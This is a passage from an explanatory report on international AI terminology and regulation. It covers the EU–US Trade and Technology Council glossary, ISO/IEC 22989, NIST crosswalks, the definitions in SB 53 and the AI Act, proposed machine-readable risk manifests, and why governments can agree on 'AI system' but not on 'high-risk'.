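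A developer might leave a chatbot's trained parameters unchanged but give it new standing instructions and let it run programs on users' computers. If "model" means the whole system, the developer may have deployed a substantially modified model and need to publish a new transparency report, but if it means only the parameters and their architecture, the model has not changed. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so two of them could treat the same change differently.

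### The EU–US list of terms

The EU and the United States tried to agree on a longer list through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials set up in 2021. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2023 and defined 65 terms. The second edition names six experts: three from NIST, one from the European Commission, one from the Brussels think tank CEPS and one from InTouchAI.EU.

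For many terms, the experts compared an EU definition with an American one, then chose one or combined them. Some of the definitions differed in substance. The European source defined "adversarial machine learning" as an input designed to trick a model, while the American source defined it as the practice of defending models against such inputs. The first edition combined the two definitions. The second defined the term only as a field of study, which is clearer.

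Even full agreement on a term could leave the law unchanged. The EU and the United States both took their definition of "profiling" from the EU's data protection law. In the EU, profiling determines whether the maker of an applicant-ranking tool can claim an exception from the high-risk rules. The United States has no federal equivalent of those rules, so the shared definition gave American companies no new duties or exemptions.

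The experts left out terms that legislators were still debating, to avoid interfering. An annex lists 41 of these "pending" terms, including "artificial intelligence", "foundation models", "provider", "developer", "risk", "harm" and "incident". For the same reason, the experts left out "high-risk" and "general-purpose AI", which the EU was then negotiating. SB 1047's "covered model" and "hazardous capability" did not exist yet.

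The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council released the second edition of its shared AI terminology at a meeting in Belgium in April 2024, as Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reports. *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* added 13 terms and amended 24. It copied the OECD's definition of an AI system exactly and took its definition of "deep fake" from the AI Act. The 37 new or amended terms did not include "high-risk", "general-purpose AI", "provider", "risk", "incident" or either of SB 1047's terms.

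The experts' caution was understandable, but it meant they could define a disputed legal term only after legislators had settled it, when a shared definition was least likely to influence the law. They also read too much into the public's response when they took the lack of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. There were only 34 contributions in total, so the silence could equally mean that few people had studied those terms.

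Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) called the April meeting the Council's last for the time being, and no third edition of the list appears to have followed. By March 2025 the forum's future was in doubt. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes the Council's successes as limited but credits it with unifying the two sides' approach to AI terminology. That credit is too generous, since the first edition explicitly did not aim for complete harmonisation and left out most of the terms that allocate legal duties.

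### What technical standards can do

Standards bodies have gone further with technical vocabulary. In 2022 two international organisations, ISO and IEC, published *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989). The European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in 2023, which obliged the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, to adopt it too. Companies can still choose whether to use the standard, including in those countries.

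A common vocabulary helps engineers, auditors and customers to understand one another's documents. It has not produced one meaning of "model", however:

| Source | What a "model" is |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | A representation of something, such as a process or data |
| EU–US list, second edition | A core component of an AI system |
| California SB 53 | A kind of system |
| EU AI Act | Not defined on its own |

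NIST publishes its own glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, and tables called crosswalks that match parts of its voluntary risk management framework with parts of other documents. A row might connect the framework's advice on human oversight with a foreign guideline on the same subject. A company that already follows the framework can use a crosswalk to find records it can reuse and gaps it still has to fill.

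Glossaries and crosswalks cannot change a statute's scope. Even if the maker of the ranking tool adopted every ISO definition and completed every NIST table, the EU would still class the tool as high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. Similarly, a model trained with 4×10^25 operations would remain outside SB 53 however its developer described it.

Standards can affect what a company does once a law covers it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their approach to incorporating national and international standards. The act doesn't specify which standards to use, so developers can choose different ones, though their choices will be public.

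The EU gives more legal weight to harmonised standards. If a company follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Adopting an international standard as a European one does not have this effect, so ISO/IEC 22989 does not create that presumption for the AI Act. Few harmonised standards for the Act exist yet, and even a complete set would only help providers meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers would still have to use the Act itself to work out whether their system was high-risk.

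### Proposals for common protocols

Wasi and colleagues argue that countries can keep their own laws and still exchange information about AI in a common format. They propose a "risk manifest", a structured, machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system. The developer would record the system's version, intended use, data sources, known limitations and test results. Another section would record how each legal regime classifies the system.

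For example, one common measure of bias, the disparate impact ratio, divides the rate at which a system selects people from a disadvantaged group by the rate for a more favoured group. If the ranking tool recommended 40% of male applicants and 34.8% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.87. Suppose one country required at least 0.8 and another at least 0.9. Both regulators could use the same entry in the manifest, but the tool would pass only in the first country.

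Countries may also disagree about which measure of fairness to use. The proposal would require developers to report which measure they chose and why, so a regulator could see whether it differed from the one the regulator uses. If it did, the developer might have to run another test, but could report the result in the same format.

A digital signature would show whether anyone had altered the file after signing, but not whether the developer had tested the system honestly, so independent auditors would rerun the tests on the same data. Wasi and colleagues expect manifests to spread partly through government purchasing. They compare this with the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became common after the US government began requiring it from suppliers.

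Their evidence consists mainly of such comparisons. They argue that the EU's data protection law succeeded partly because companies could put it into practice through ISO 27001, an information security standard. They acknowledge that ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages security, whereas a manifest would describe how a product behaves, and an AI product can behave differently when given unfamiliar inputs. A trial in which regulators in two countries accepted the same file would be much stronger evidence.

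The manifest also wouldn't solve the problem of classification. The paper's example is a tool that helps decide which patients need care first. Its EU entry is "high_risk", a legal class, while its American entry is "MANAGE", a group of activities in NIST's voluntary framework. A computer can store both entries, but they aren't equivalent, and someone who knows the AI Act must still decide whether "high_risk" is correct.

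The proposal concentrates on bias, energy use and the origin of data, measures that suit hiring software better than frontier models. A manifest for frontier developers would also need figures for training compute and revenue.

Faveri and colleagues propose a slower, broader programme. Their plan for governments starts with standardisation in the first 18 months, moves on to pilot projects and systems for verifying compliance, and ends with cross-border integration in the fifth year. They support it with four case studies: nanotechnology, the EU's sharing of environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. One lesson they draw is to establish definitions and measurement standards early.

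Nanotechnology is a useful comparison because the EU defined "nanomaterial" before it had good ways to apply the definition. The definition, which the European Commission recommended in 2011, depended mainly on the share of particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Researchers in the NanoDefine project then had to develop practical ways to measure that share. Definitions based on compute carry a similar risk if legislators agree on a threshold without agreeing on which operations to count.

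### Why governments could agree on "AI system"

Agreeing on what AI is commits a government to little. According to OECD (2024), the OECD's definition is meant to establish what counts as an AI system for its own recommendation, which is not binding. A government can use the same definition in a law and still decide later which systems to regulate. Under the AI Act, for example, a spam filter can be an AI system without being high-risk.

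A government that adopted the EU's definition of "high-risk" into its own law would have to either accept the EU's judgement about which uses need special rules or attach different duties to the same term. Raising or lowering the threshold for a "frontier model" changes which companies have to publish reports. Consistent with this, the nine frameworks that CSIS compared agreed more on methods than on scope.

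The basic definition does have some legal consequences. When a bank scores loan applicants with a formula its staff wrote by hand, the EU's high-risk rules apply only if the formula counts as an AI system. The Commission has had to publish guidelines on such questions. But few companies' duties depend on the answers, so governments had less to lose by compromising on the definition.

Legislators can also agree on terms that determine who has legal duties. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "frontier model" because they had similar aims and because the later states could add their own duties, such as Illinois's audit requirement. The main obstacle to shared terms between the EU and the United States is therefore disagreement about whom to regulate.

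### Does early agreement fix mistakes in place?

Critics of early standards worry that a definition will spread before anyone knows whether it is good, and will then be too hard to change. The history of the OECD's wording gives them some support. The 2020 US statute still has "human-defined objectives" and lists only predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, which is an awkward fit for a program that composes music. The OECD has since updated its definition, but Congress would have to amend the statute to match. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used the older wording.

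Sun and colleagues found that convergence also spread the OECD's unclear distinction between a model and a system. That distinction had become harder to draw in 2022, when the OECD simplified its framework by merging the concept of the model as a representation of the world with that of the logic that turns inputs into outputs.

Wasi and colleagues answer this objection by proposing versioned definitions. An international body would maintain a stable core and revise it every few years, while separate modules for particular fields could change faster. They accept that frequent updates could tire companies and force them to repeat certifications. Versioning would also work better for file formats than for statutes, because a legislature that copies a definition has to amend its law when the original changes. The legislature could instead refer to the latest version of an outside standard, but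 this would let an unelected body change the law's scope.

Countries can share a term and set different thresholds for it. W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, a machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI, similarly draws its general concepts largely from ISO/IEC 22989 and keeps concepts specific to the AI Act in a separate extension. If the EU changed one of its legal categories, the editors could update the extension without rewriting the general vocabulary.

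This approach works best for things people can measure, such as training compute, because readers expect a number next to the term. It works less well for "high-risk", because the label implies a threshold without stating it. A customer who learns that a product is not high-risk has no reason to ask which country's list its maker used.
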